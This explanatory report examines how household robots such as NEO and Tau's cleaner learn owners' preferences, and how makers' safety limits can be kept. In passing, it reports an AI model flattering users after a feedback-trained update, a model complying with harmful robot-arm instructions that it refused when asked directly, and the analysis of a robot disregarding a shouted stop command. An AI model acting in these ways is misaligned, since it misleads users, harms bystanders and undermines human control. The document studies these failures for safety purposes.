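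To measure how much adaptation helps, researchers would need homes that were not used in training. Each household would live with the fixed pooled model for several weeks and with a version that learns from corrections for several more, in random order. Owners could move the robot whenever they liked, and the researchers would count how often they did so towards the end of each period. In a third period, Astro would follow a map coloured by the owner, to test whether learning from corrections works better than asking once. Colouring a map takes little effort, so learning would not be worthwhile if it took a month of corrections to reach the same result.

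Such a study would need roughly 160 homes to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit from adaptation, if adaptation improved on the pooled model by as much as the pooled model improved on the walking-path rule (an effect size of 0.22). Astro has enough owners for that, but Lee and colleagues had to recruit fellow employees because company policy limited the data they could collect from customers.

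## The 1X NEO and other home robots on sale

Astro has no arms, so its owners' preferences mostly concern where it goes. NEO, a human-shaped robot made by 1X, has arms and hands, so its owners will also care how it folds a towel. The robot is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X promised that NEO would learn new skills with continued use. The company's own staff do most of the teaching, though a buyer could easily take the promise to mean that the robot learns from its owner.

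### Orders and deliveries

1X took bookings for 10,000 robots within five days of the October 2025 launch, which filled its production capacity for the following year. A booking requires only a refundable $200 deposit, so some may never become sales.

Six months later, the most common question from buyers was where their robots were. 1X answered in *NEO Factory* (2026) that some customers would get one in 2026 and others later. Robots from its California factory were going first to 1X employees, who test them at home. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* likewise reported that customer deliveries would begin only after this testing.

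Reports from the autumn disagree on whether NEO had reached homes. The headline of Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian technology magazine article from 25 October, means "Humanoids have finally come to our apartments, but with one awkward catch". The article describes pre-orders, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. Nine days later, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and noted that the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had promised to get robots into homes before the end of the year.

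Neither article names a private customer who has a NEO or gives the number delivered. As of early November 2026, the only people known to have the robot at home were 1X employees. Information about what owners can do with it therefore comes from the company and journalists who have tried it.

### Chores, rooms and remote sessions

Owners can schedule chores for NEO in an app or ask for one out loud. NEO should be able to open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the first day. Owners can also control the robot remotely with the app and a virtual-reality headset. 1X's product page presents this as a way to use the robot and doesn't mention using it to teach the robot.

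If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an Expert. The employee then controls the robot remotely to do the chore. According to Компьютерра, the operator can connect only with the owner's permission, the owner can have people blurred in the picture and put rooms off limits, and a ring of light on the robot's head shows that a session is under way. But the first buyers have to accept that a 1X employee will see them and their homes through the cameras.

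Early owners may need many of these sessions. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with a NEO that put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table and folded her sweater, all controlled by an operator in a headset. Fortune (2025) reported that 1X expected the robot to do most household tasks by itself by 2026. On its product page, however, the company offers early owners only "basic autonomy" that will grow over time.

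### Settings, memory and training

1X describes NEO as personalised and as able to learn, but these words cover three separate things. Suppose an owner does laundry on Tuesdays and likes towels folded in thirds:

| | Owner's settings | Robot's memory | Company's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner does | Schedules laundry for Tuesday | Mentions liking towels in thirds | Books a session in which an employee folds the towels |
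| What changes | The schedule in the app | Information that NEO can recall later | The shared model, once 1X has retrained it |
| Where it changes | This home | This home | Potentially every home with a NEO |
| How to reverse it | Edit the schedule | Delete the memory, if the app allows it | Nothing the owner can do directly |

Only the setting is sure to have the effect the owner expects. 1X says on its product page that NEO's memory "retains information to personalize your experience", and the launch statement describes this as continuity across conversations. Its examples of personal help are appointments, birthdays, grocery lists and language lessons. Neither description indicates that a remembered remark would change how the robot moves its arms.

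*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise treats memory and training as separate paths for a robot's experience. NEO could therefore store its owner's preference for towels folded in thirds and continue to fold them in half.

Marketing is least clear about training. According to the launch statement, an Expert session helps NEO learn while it gets the job done, and the robot's abilities grow "with every software update". A 1X press release about a newer model has the headline "NEO's Starting to Learn On Its Own". It's more likely that the recording is combined with recordings from other homes and that any improvement arrives months later, on everyone's robot, than that a robot learns the skill on the spot, as the marketing implies. The session may well help the shared model to grip towels, but, as with the stacked plates, pooling could average out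 this family's preference for folding them in thirds.

### How a correction changes the policy

1X's launch statement doesn't explain how remote sessions improve the robot's policy. Physical Intelligence, which develops models to control many kinds of robots, has published a detailed method of its own. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that practises a task, receives some corrections and trains on the results.

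First, the robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts a trained operator takes control to fix a mistake. A second neural network, the value function, then learns to estimate how much longer the robot will need, based on the camera images and the instruction. A failed attempt counts as having taken a very long time.

The computer uses these estimates to score each action by its advantage, which is roughly the time it saved:

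advantage = expected time left before the action − time spent on it − expected time left afterwards

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function estimates that it needs another 100 seconds. The robot spends 10 seconds flattening a sleeve, and the estimate falls to 70. The advantage is 100 − 10 − 70 = 20. If the sleeve slips instead and the estimate rises to 120, the advantage is 100 − 10 − 120 = −30.

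The computer labels actions above each task's cut-off "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative", and the policy trains on all of them with the labels attached. Bad attempts are useful because the policy learns what distinguishes them from good ones. When the robot goes back to work, its instructions include the positive label, so it favours the kind of action that saved time in practice.

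Every action the operator takes while correcting the robot gets the positive label, whatever the value function would have estimated. The researchers repeat the whole process if they want further improvement. They start each round of training from the original general model instead of the latest version, because this helped stop the policy from drifting over several rounds.

### Faster laundry and a collar facing up

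The robots in these experiments were pairs of arms on a fixed mount, not humanoids. They practised folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and cut failures by about half for espresso and for button-up shirts, the hardest laundry tested. One policy made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

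Three other experiments show how much practice this takes:

| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour, after a drop in the first round |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections | 97% success |

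The collar experiment comes closest to teaching a household preference. The earlier policy often folded the shirt with the collar facing down, so the researchers counted only a centred, upward-facing collar as a success. The robot learned to fold it that way from success and failure labels alone. An owner who prefers shirts folded in thirds could teach the robot in the same way, by marking any other fold as a failure.

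But it took 1,200 attempts, all with the same orange shirt laid flat in the same position. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so the folding took up to 67 hours. A family that washes ten T-shirts a week would need more than two years to provide that many attempts. A company with robots in 120 such homes could collect them in a week, but the robots would learn a single way of folding from them only if all 120 families wanted the collar the same way up.

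The reward depends only on success and speed, so an owner who would rather have a quieter robot than a faster one could express that only by marking noisy attempts as failures.

### Staff make the corrections

π\*0.6 was trained with help from people working on the experiment, not owners using the robot for their own chores. Expert teleoperators corrected it, others judged each attempt on several measures of quality, which the researchers combined into the success label, and someone had to reset the scene between attempts.

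This matters because the method labels every correction as positive. Amin and colleagues call that reasonable if experts always correct the robot well, but they acknowledge that even experts are inconsistent and can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. An owner wearing a headset for the first time would do worse, and the method would still label the owner's fumbling, or even deliberate sabotage, as positive. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoids that work in shops, keeps the same rule.

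A company could reduce the risk by scoring owners' corrections like any other action. A clumsy rescue that wasted time would then get a negative label, but so would a correction that slowed the robot because its owner wanted it to be gentle. The value function treats both as lost time, so its scores can't be used to separate bad corrections from unusual preferences.

Staff also do the correcting in commercial use. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a Weave Robotics laundry robot using Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model ran by itself 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner's. In an account published by Physical Intelligence, a partner that folds laundry for homes and laundromats reports better folds, less time per garment and fewer interventions by its remote specialists. These measures suit a laundry business, but if a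 customer wanted a shirt on a hanger and the robot folded it neatly, nobody would step in and the shirt would count as a success.

### Coaching in words

Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7*, relies less on practising each task separately. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it on demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings of earlier models at work. It operated an espresso machine about as well as models that had practised that task, although it had not practised the task itself.

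Mixing good and bad recordings would normally produce a model that averages them. To prevent this, the researchers labeled each recording with a description of how the robot had done the job, which can include its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether it made a mistake. The working robot's instructions can then specify a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. Staff annotators assign the quality scores, so a 5 reflects their idea of a well-folded shirt.

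The same approach could help with the towels. If the recordings were labeled to show whether each towel was folded in halves or thirds, one shared model could learn both folds, and a note in each robot's memory could specify which to use. This would work only if the model followed the note, and the older π0.5 mostly failed to do so in Li and colleagues' tests with mugs. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 follows varied instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but not whether it keeps to a particular household's preferences.

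A person can also coach π0.7 in words. In one experiment, someone talked the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The recorded coaching can then train a higher-level policy that chooses the next step and passes it to the part of the model that moves the arms. After this training, the robot can do the whole task without a coach.

This suits owners much better than teleoperation, because most people can explain how to use their own air fryer. It's less suitable for preferences that are hard to put into words, such as how firmly to scrub a pan. The company also has to do the training, rather than the robot, and would need a reason to do it for a single kitchen.

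Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence's customers have been able to upload their own data, adjust the company's models and use them to control their own robots over the internet. A robot maker could in principle use this service to train a separate copy for each home, but it would have to pay for every copy, and the robots' camera images would have to leave the house.

### A cleaner that can't hear the customer

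Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, rents out a humanoid robot instead of selling one. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* describes the service, which launched in July 2026 and costs $30 an hour. The service is invitation-only, and the company has eight robots, most of which it uses for development. An operator and an AI system control the robot together as it vacuums, wipes surfaces and clears clutter.

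Customers can mark any room, area or object as off limits, and the robot enters bedrooms and bathrooms only if the customer asks for those rooms when booking. As with NEO's settings, these instructions take effect straight away, but here that is because a human operator reads them before the visit. The robot itself may have learned nothing about the household by the next visit.

Giving feedback during the visit is harder. According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, an adult must stay home the whole time. But Tau has disabled the robot's microphones to protect privacy. The operator can speak to the customer but can't hear them, so a customer who sees the robot put knives in the wrong drawer can't correct it by speaking. NEO's owners can talk to their robot, although it's unclear how much that changes the way it does a chore.

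Other companies offer robot cleaning with varying amounts of human help. The Gadgeteer (2026) mentions Gatsby, which charged $150 a visit and said its humanoid had cleaned a San Francisco home without an operator in May, and X Square Robot, whose robots reportedly work alongside human cleaners in Chinese homes for about $7. The Gadgeteer doubts that Tau can keep its price at $30 while every visit takes an hour of an operator's time. The cost of operators gives Tau a strong incentive to train robots that work without them, and it needs its customers' video to do so.

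### Recordings from inside the home

As a condition of Tau's service, cameras on the robot's head and wrists record throughout the visit. The company trains its models on the footage as recorded, without blurring people's faces. Its operators, supervisors, support staff and engineers can see the footage in various circumstances, as can contractors who store and process it. Tau says it doesn't sell personal information or use facial recognition. It also says that learning from real homes is the only way it knows to build a robot that works alone.

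Børnich gives a similar reason for recording NEO's owners: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." He also argues that NEO is safer than a human cleaner because 1X monitors its operators. That monitoring may reassure someone who worries about theft or snooping during a session, but it doesn't address the recording itself, and human cleaners don't usually record the homes they clean.

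1X offers blurring, which Tau doesn't. Компьютерра's description doesn't specify whether 1X blurs the operator's view, the recording kept for training, or both. Blurring faces also leaves other things visible, such as medicine on a shelf or a letter on the table. Off-limits rooms protect more, because the robot never records what is in them, but it also can't learn to clean them.

NEO carries a powerful computer, so it can make many decisions without sending video elsewhere. During a remote session, however, the operator needs to see through its cameras. An owner who wants privacy therefore has reason to prefer a robot that works by itself, but the first robots to reach homes will be the ones that need the most help from operators. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* says an intruder is very unlikely to take over a NEO and search someone's home, but it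 treats privacy and security as inseparable.

OECD's *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data* (2026) describes Shift, a New York company that cleans homes for free and films the work with head-mounted cameras to collect training data for household robots. Shift reportedly anonymises personal data. Its customers get a clear benefit in return for the recordings, while a NEO owner pays $20,000 for the robot and may also supply similar recordings.

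Customers can't fully undo a decision to let Tau's robot record their home. Tau keeps footage indefinitely unless a customer asks for its deletion, and it keeps written service records for seven years. Customers can put a room, such as the bedroom, off limits for the next visit. But once footage has entered the training process, the company can't remove an individual visit from it. Tau promises not to use the footage again, but says that it cannot "un-train" a model that has already learned from it.

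## Safety limits that an owner's feedback must not change

A company that trains a model on its customers' reactions can weaken a safeguard without meaning to. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

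According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. One update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

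The usual tests did not reveal the problem, since the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

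The same thing could happen to a home robot whose reward adds up several goals, including the owner's approval. Owners tend to approve of a quick robot, so the terms for speed would grow and safety would count for less. Asking owners whether they like the new behaviour wouldn't reveal the problem, because most people will like a faster robot until it hurts someone.

The episode is only partly comparable to a household robot learning from its owner. OpenAI changed one shared model, and its staff noticed the problem within days. A robot that learns in a single home may have nobody watching it except its owner. OpenAI also restored the old model in about a day, but restoring a robot's old policy doesn't undo an injury such as a burn. However, a robot's maker can set limits on its movements that no reward signal affects, and it's much harder to write such a limit against flattery.

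### Why a penalty is not a limit

Suppose a robot has to carry a hot pan from the stove to the table. Route A takes 20 seconds and passes close to a toddler. Route B takes 35 seconds and stays well away. The robot scores each route with this formula:

score = −w × seconds − 10 if the route passes close to a child

The weight w represents how much the owner minds waiting, and the robot learns it from feedback.

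| w | Score of route A | Score of route B | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20 | −17.5 | B |
| 0.67 | −23.3 | −23.3 | Either |
| 0.8 | −26 | −28 | A |

At first w is 0.5 and the robot takes route B. The owner then complains several times that the robot is slow, which raises w to 0.8, and the robot switches to route A. It switches when w passes 10/15, or about 0.67, where the 15 seconds saved are worth exactly as much as the penalty. The owner never mentioned the toddler and may have meant that the robot was slow with the laundry.

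A hard constraint removes route A before the robot compares any scores. Route B is then the only option, whatever the value of w.

A bigger penalty only raises the value of w at which the robot changes routes. With a penalty of 100, that value would be 6.7. If the software never lets w exceed 2, any penalty above 30 will keep the robot on route B, but the child's safety then depends on the cap on w. A longer detour would also need a bigger penalty.

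A hard constraint can leave a robot with no permitted route, for example when the toddler is standing in the only doorway. A robot with only a penalty for breaking the limit would go through anyway, but a robot with a hard constraint needs something safe to do instead, such as putting the pan back on the stove and telling an adult.

### Limits during training

In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot learns from two numbers, a reward for doing the job and a cost for doing something unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) counts a policy as safe if its expected total cost doesn't exceed a fixed threshold. If passing close to a toddler has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.01 per trip, the robot may do so on one trip in a hundred, on average.

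A common way to enforce the threshold is to adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the average cost is above the threshold and lowering it when the cost is below. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, describe this adjustable number as the average penalty for breaking a constraint. In the pan example, if w rose to 0.8, training would raise the penalty from 10 to just over 12, and the robot would go back to route B. The owner's impatience can't outweigh safety for long, as long as training continues and counts the cost correctly.

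But this limits only the average, so a policy that meets the limit can still make a pass that burns the child. A threshold of zero would in principle forbid every close pass, but the policy is usually a neural network with limited experience, and it may behave differently in a kitchen unlike any it has practised in.

### Checking each action

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or alters the unsafe ones. Feedback that changes the policy does not change the filter.

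The CarryOn robot that remembered sandwich preferences also had a filter that checked the geometry of its movements. Wang and colleagues tested the filter on simulated tasks, using a policy that had already received extra training on safe demonstrations. The policy broke a safety constraint in 52.6% of attempts without the filter and 6.1% with it. In another test, they put an obstacle in the robot's way. With the filter, the policy completed the task without touching the obstacle every time. Without the filter, it failed to do so in all 20 attempts.

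The filter didn't make the robot much more useful, though. On the simulated tasks, the robot completed the job without a violation in 25.6% of attempts with the filter, compared with 25.3% without it. In another 68% of attempts with the filter, it broke no constraint but didn't finish the job. An owner whose robot fails to finish that often will want to switch the filter off.

Geometric safety checks can't prevent harm that involves no collision. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a small robot arm and gave it three harmful instructions, five times each: put vitamins in the children's snack bowl, chocolate on the cat's plate and a knife in the toy basket. The control software's safety check limited only the arm's speed and range. The model attempted the task all 15 times and completed it four times. The other attempts failed because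 of problems handling the objects, not because the model objected.

The model could recognise the danger when asked. Grover showed it the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives, such as putting the knife on the cutting board. When it was controlling the arm, its output had mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 steps.

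Grover therefore proposes asking this question before the robot first moves. The question is easy to add, but the evidence comes from one model and one robot arm, and Grover tested it on recorded images instead of in a working robot. The instructions in the test also made the danger obvious. A check made only at the start can't detect hazards that appear later, such as a toddler walking in during the task.

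*LEASH* (2026) is broader, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. Across six models, the rate of harm ranged from 9% to 77%. Adding a safety layer with three checkpoints reduced the rate. However, the planner and all three checkpoints use the same safety policy, so a danger missing from that policy could get past all of them.

### Written rules and the ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind has tried to give robots this kind of judgement through a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that the robot's model takes into account when deciding what to do. According to Inquirer Technology's *Google robot constitution keeps humans safe*, an early system called AutoRT had rules against tasks involving people, animals, electrical appliances or sharp objects. Those rules would also stop a home robot from feeding the cat, using the toaster or washing a knife. Google also recommended protections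 that don't depend on language, including an automatic stop if the force on the robot's joints gets too high.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated constitutions automatically from real-world data. They also built the ASIMOV benchmark, which has 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions and is based partly on hospital injury reports. Even the best system agreed with the desired answers only 84.3% of the time.

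People can read a constitution, and an owner's ratings don't change it. But it only works if the model follows it. Li and colleagues found that robot policies often failed to follow a preference stated in their instructions, and they could also fail to follow a safety rule stated there.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, released a smaller second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

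- The first has 319 written scenarios based on injury reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury and predict what a proposed action would do.
- The second has 287 generated videos of a situation becoming dangerous. The model has to recognise the risk and identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury.
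- The third has 164 pairs of a picture and a physical limit, such as a robot that can't lift more than 20 kilograms. The model has to point to the objects that it may handle.

Three leading models from September 2025 identified the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, where the best score was 74%. Two of them were less accurate with videos than with text, Claude Opus 4.1 by 27% and GPT-5 by 40%. The models broke the physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment to intervene within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average, a long time if a child is reaching for a pan.

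Newer models do far better on related tests. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe as a high-level brain for robots, plans the work and passes the movements to a vision-language-action model. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a review on the blog of a company that sells customer-support software, gives these scores from DeepMind's launch:

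| Model | Following safety instructions | Awareness of people within one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

DeepMind's earlier robotics model did much worse than two general-purpose models, so a model made for robots isn't necessarily the safer choice. The three best models scored higher for following instructions than for awareness of people. They handle an instruction such as "stay away from children" almost perfectly but are less reliable at detecting that a child is present.

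At the same time, DeepMind released the newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests decisions made while running a robot. Google DeepMind lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, withholding tasks that the movement model can't do, and asking for help when something is unclear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) refers readers to a technical report for the details, and Utomo notes that the launch post gives no scores for this benchmark. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that no current test measures, on a real robot, the total time from the start of a danger to the robot's response.

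Google DeepMind doesn't present its models as sufficient protection. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for nearby people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which surely includes carrying a hot pan past a toddler. For an earlier model that runs on the robot itself, its *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends adding both a reasoning model to identify dangers and separate low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force.

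### When the robot misses the toddler

Most of these limits depend on what the robot has recognised in the room. The table shows what each one can prevent, and what happens if the robot doesn't notice a toddler behind a chair.

| Limit | What it can prevent | If the robot misses the toddler |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint on routes | An impatient owner's feedback outweighing safety | Route A seems clear, so the robot takes it |
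| Constrained reinforcement learning | A policy that is unsafe too often | Training doesn't count the close pass as a cost |
| Geometric safety filter | Collisions with objects the robot has detected | The filter allows the movement |
| Written rules | Harmful instructions, even without a collision | The model sees no reason to apply the rule about children |
| Caps on force and speed | Hard impacts | They still work, but a hot pan burns at any speed |

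A hard constraint protects the toddler from a change in w, but not from the robot's failure to detect the toddler. If the robot detects the toddler on 93 trips out of 100, it will take route A on the other seven. A robot with the original penalty and a w of 0.5 would do the same.

The maker can allow for this by removing route A unless the robot is almost certain that no child is there. The robot will then often take the long way through an empty kitchen, and the owner will have more reason to complain.

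Perception also takes time. Wang and colleagues' filter needed 21 milliseconds for each check, but processing the camera images took 171 milliseconds. A toddler walking at one metre per second covers 17 centimetres in that time. Utomo reports that the streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts only one image per second, so the same toddler could walk a metre between two images, which is the entire distance in the proximity test. A model working at that speed can help plan a safe route, but the robot needs a faster system to stop its arm.

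### Letting owners teach limits

A maker can't know every danger in every home, such as a loose stair rail or a resident who bruises easily. People also differ in what feels safe. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot waiter that some diners are happy to have within a foot or two and others want further away. The researchers developed what was, to their knowledge, the first method for learning safety limits from people's feedback while the robot is working.

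The robot plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again. It may move only where a weighted sum of features, like the rewards in the cup-carrying experiments, stays below zero. The person corrects it by giving a direction, such as left or right, and each correction rules out some of the possible weights. The size of the correction doesn't matter, so a nervous owner's hard shove teaches the robot no more than a gentle push in the same direction.

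The method has a proven upper bound on the number of corrections needed to learn the limit. If no limit in its range fits the person's corrections, the method reports that none fits. This is an improvement on the robot that misclassified a concern about a laptop as caution around people and assigned that error a higher probability after every answer.

The robot avoids the weakness of the fixed penalty by using one that grows without bound near the limit. For a limit of one metre, it could be

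penalty = −γ × ln(distance in metres − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm and γ sets how cautious the robot is. With γ at 1, the penalty is 0.7 at 1.5 metres, 2.3 at 1.1 metres and 4.6 at 1.01 metres, and it becomes infinite at exactly one metre. An impatient owner can make the robot pass closer to the limit but never across it.

Xie and colleagues tested the method with people in two simulated games and with a real robot arm that poured water. The method learned limits from a few tens of corrections, but it assumes that people's corrections generally point towards safety. An owner who pushed the robot towards the shortcut to save time would teach it that the shortcut was safe.

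Owners can also label recordings. In Chirra and colleagues' method, a person watches the robot's movements and marks each short stretch as safe or unsafe. A stretch counts as unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe, so the robot may also learn to avoid harmless moments just before or after the unsafe one. If the labels are correct and the examples cover every situation, these errors always make the robot more cautious. A family can't provide examples of every situation, though, and the researchers tested the method only in simulations.

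Comparisons have a different weakness, because they don't show how much worse one behaviour is than another. An owner may prefer a safe route to one that brushes the curtains, and also to one that passes close to the toddler, but these choices don't show that the second danger is far more serious. Papadimitriou and Brown have people sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and specify how far apart the groups are. Their method turns these gaps into penalties of different sizes, but feedback about speed could still outweigh them.

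Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, looked for limits that many people share. They assumed that each person's reward has an individual part and a common part, which subtracts a large penalty K for anything unsafe. They proved that a reward learned from unlimited comparisons will rank every safe movement above every unsafe one if

K > 2 × number of steps × the most that anyone's individual taste can add or subtract per step

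For a movement of 20 steps and tastes worth at most 1 point per step, K would have to be more than 40, which means people would have to care more about safety than about everything else combined.

The learned reward also reflects the majority's tastes. In a simulation where one group contributed ten times as much data as the other, the reward correctly favoured safe movements but overvalued those liked by the group that contributed more. Using the learned reward for a new task would also require a weight to balance it against the task's reward, which brings back the problem of w.

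Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills from the crowd's preferences and train a second policy to combine them for the new task. Since the skills reflect the shared concern for safety, combining them usually produces safe behaviour, and the method greatly reduced violations in simulations. But a crowd can teach a robot only about dangers that its members recognise. Most families wouldn't object to a robot that leaves peanut butter on a spoon by the sink, so a household with a severely allergic child needs to set its own limit.

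### A one-way rule

Owners should be able to add limits like that one, but their feedback shouldn't be able to remove the maker's. For distances, this one-way rule is easy to write:

minimum distance = the larger of the maker's limit and the owner's limit

Suppose the maker requires the robot to keep a hot pan at least one metre from any person. If an owner asks for 1.5 metres, the robot keeps that distance. If the owner later asks for half a metre, the robot goes back to one metre, because owners can undo the limits they added but not the maker's.

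The rule is worth having because a limit that is too loose may injure a child before anyone realises, whereas one that is too strict wastes 15 seconds a trip, and the owner will notice and can change it. Experience won't necessarily correct a loose limit. If one close pass in 1,000 causes a burn, there is a 95% chance that 50 passes in a row will cause none, and the owner may have praised the robot's speed each time. The toddler and the visitors share the risk but usually give no feedback. The rule also protects against people who give false feedback on purpose, and it leaves the maker in control of any limits required by law.

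Stricter limits can make a robot less safe. If an owner bars the robot from the bathroom, it can't help someone who falls there. Several added limits may also combine to leave the robot no permitted way to do a chore. Before the owner confirms a new limit, the robot should explain what the limit will prevent it from doing.

A disabled owner who accepts a risk is a harder case. For example, a woman who can't lift her arms may want the robot to hold a cup of hot tea to her lips, but the maker's one-metre limit forbids it. Other adults risk a scald whenever they drink hot tea, and they don't need a manufacturer's permission. Andriella and colleagues count the erosion of users' autonomy among the main risks of personalised robots, and warn that systems built for an "average" user may not suit people with different abilities. A strict one-way rule would both reduce this woman's autonomy and fail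 to suit her abilities.

However, she is making a deliberate decision about one task, not asking the robot to infer from her praise that scalds are acceptable, and she is the person who could be hurt. The maker could offer a separate setting for this, with a lidded cup, a maximum temperature and a slow approach. It would apply only to her and only to drinks, and she could switch it off at any time. Her everyday feedback could make the robot slower or gentler within that setting, but it couldn't extend the setting to other tasks or people. The one-way rule would still apply to everything the robot learns, and she would keep the right to decide for herself.

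This solution makes her depend on the maker, which may not want to design and test a setting for a small number of customers. Although she knows how hot tea behaves, she would need the maker to tell her how often the robot misjudges the position of a mouth. Someone would also have to make sure that she, not a carer in a hurry, had made the decision. If her grandchild climbed onto her lap, the ordinary limit would have to apply again, which brings back the problem of whether the robot notices the child.

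### When someone tells the robot to stop

A robot can treat a command to stop as an order or as evidence about what the person wants. Jeon and colleagues treat use of the off switch as evidence. The earlier *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot that works out what they want can serve them better than one that always obeys. It also found that the robot does worse if its model of the person is wrong.

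Suppose someone shouts "Stop!" while the robot is carrying the pan. Finishing the trip is worth 5 points if the way is clear and −20 if a child is in the way, and stopping is worth 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who knows that the way is clear would shout only 0.7% of the time, while a person who sees a child would almost always shout. What the robot does next depends on how likely it thought a child was before the shout:

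| Chance of a child before the shout | Chance after the shout | Expected value of finishing | Robot's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | −10 | Stop |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | +4.6 | Continue |

The second robot carries on because it estimates that there is almost no chance anyone is there. If that estimate is wrong, the person shouting is the child's only protection. A robot that weighs the command against its own estimate is therefore least likely to obey when the estimate is most wrong.

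When an owner presses the emergency stop, the robot should stop at once and consider the reason afterwards. It could still learn the wrong lesson from the stop. Xie and colleagues' method treats everything before an emergency stop as safe, on the grounds that correcting a robot after a crash is useless. An owner who was slow to press the button after a close pass would therefore teach the robot that the pass was safe. Under the one-way rule, a stop could make the robot more cautious about what it had just done but could never count as approval of it.

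A stop command should also bypass the learned policy and go straight to the controllers that move the motors. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that six trained policies tended to start moving even without an instruction, and that adding a sentence to the prompt didn't reliably keep them still.

Those controllers need a safe way to stop. Cutting the power could make the robot drop the pan, and freezing could leave it above the child's head. It would be better to halt the wheels or legs, draw the pan in slowly and keep it level. Hansen and Xu describe a humanoid that stops when a person comes near and resumes by itself once the area is clear. That is reasonable when the robot itself has detected the person. After a shouted command, the robot should wait for someone to tell it to continue, because it may not have seen the reason for stopping.

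## Household members who want different things

When several people set safety limits for a robot, it can obey the strictest one. Ordinary preferences rarely have a strictest version. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara share a flat and a robot that vacuums it once a day. Each of them scores three possible times from 0 to 10:

| | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 5 |
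| Cara | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | 10 |
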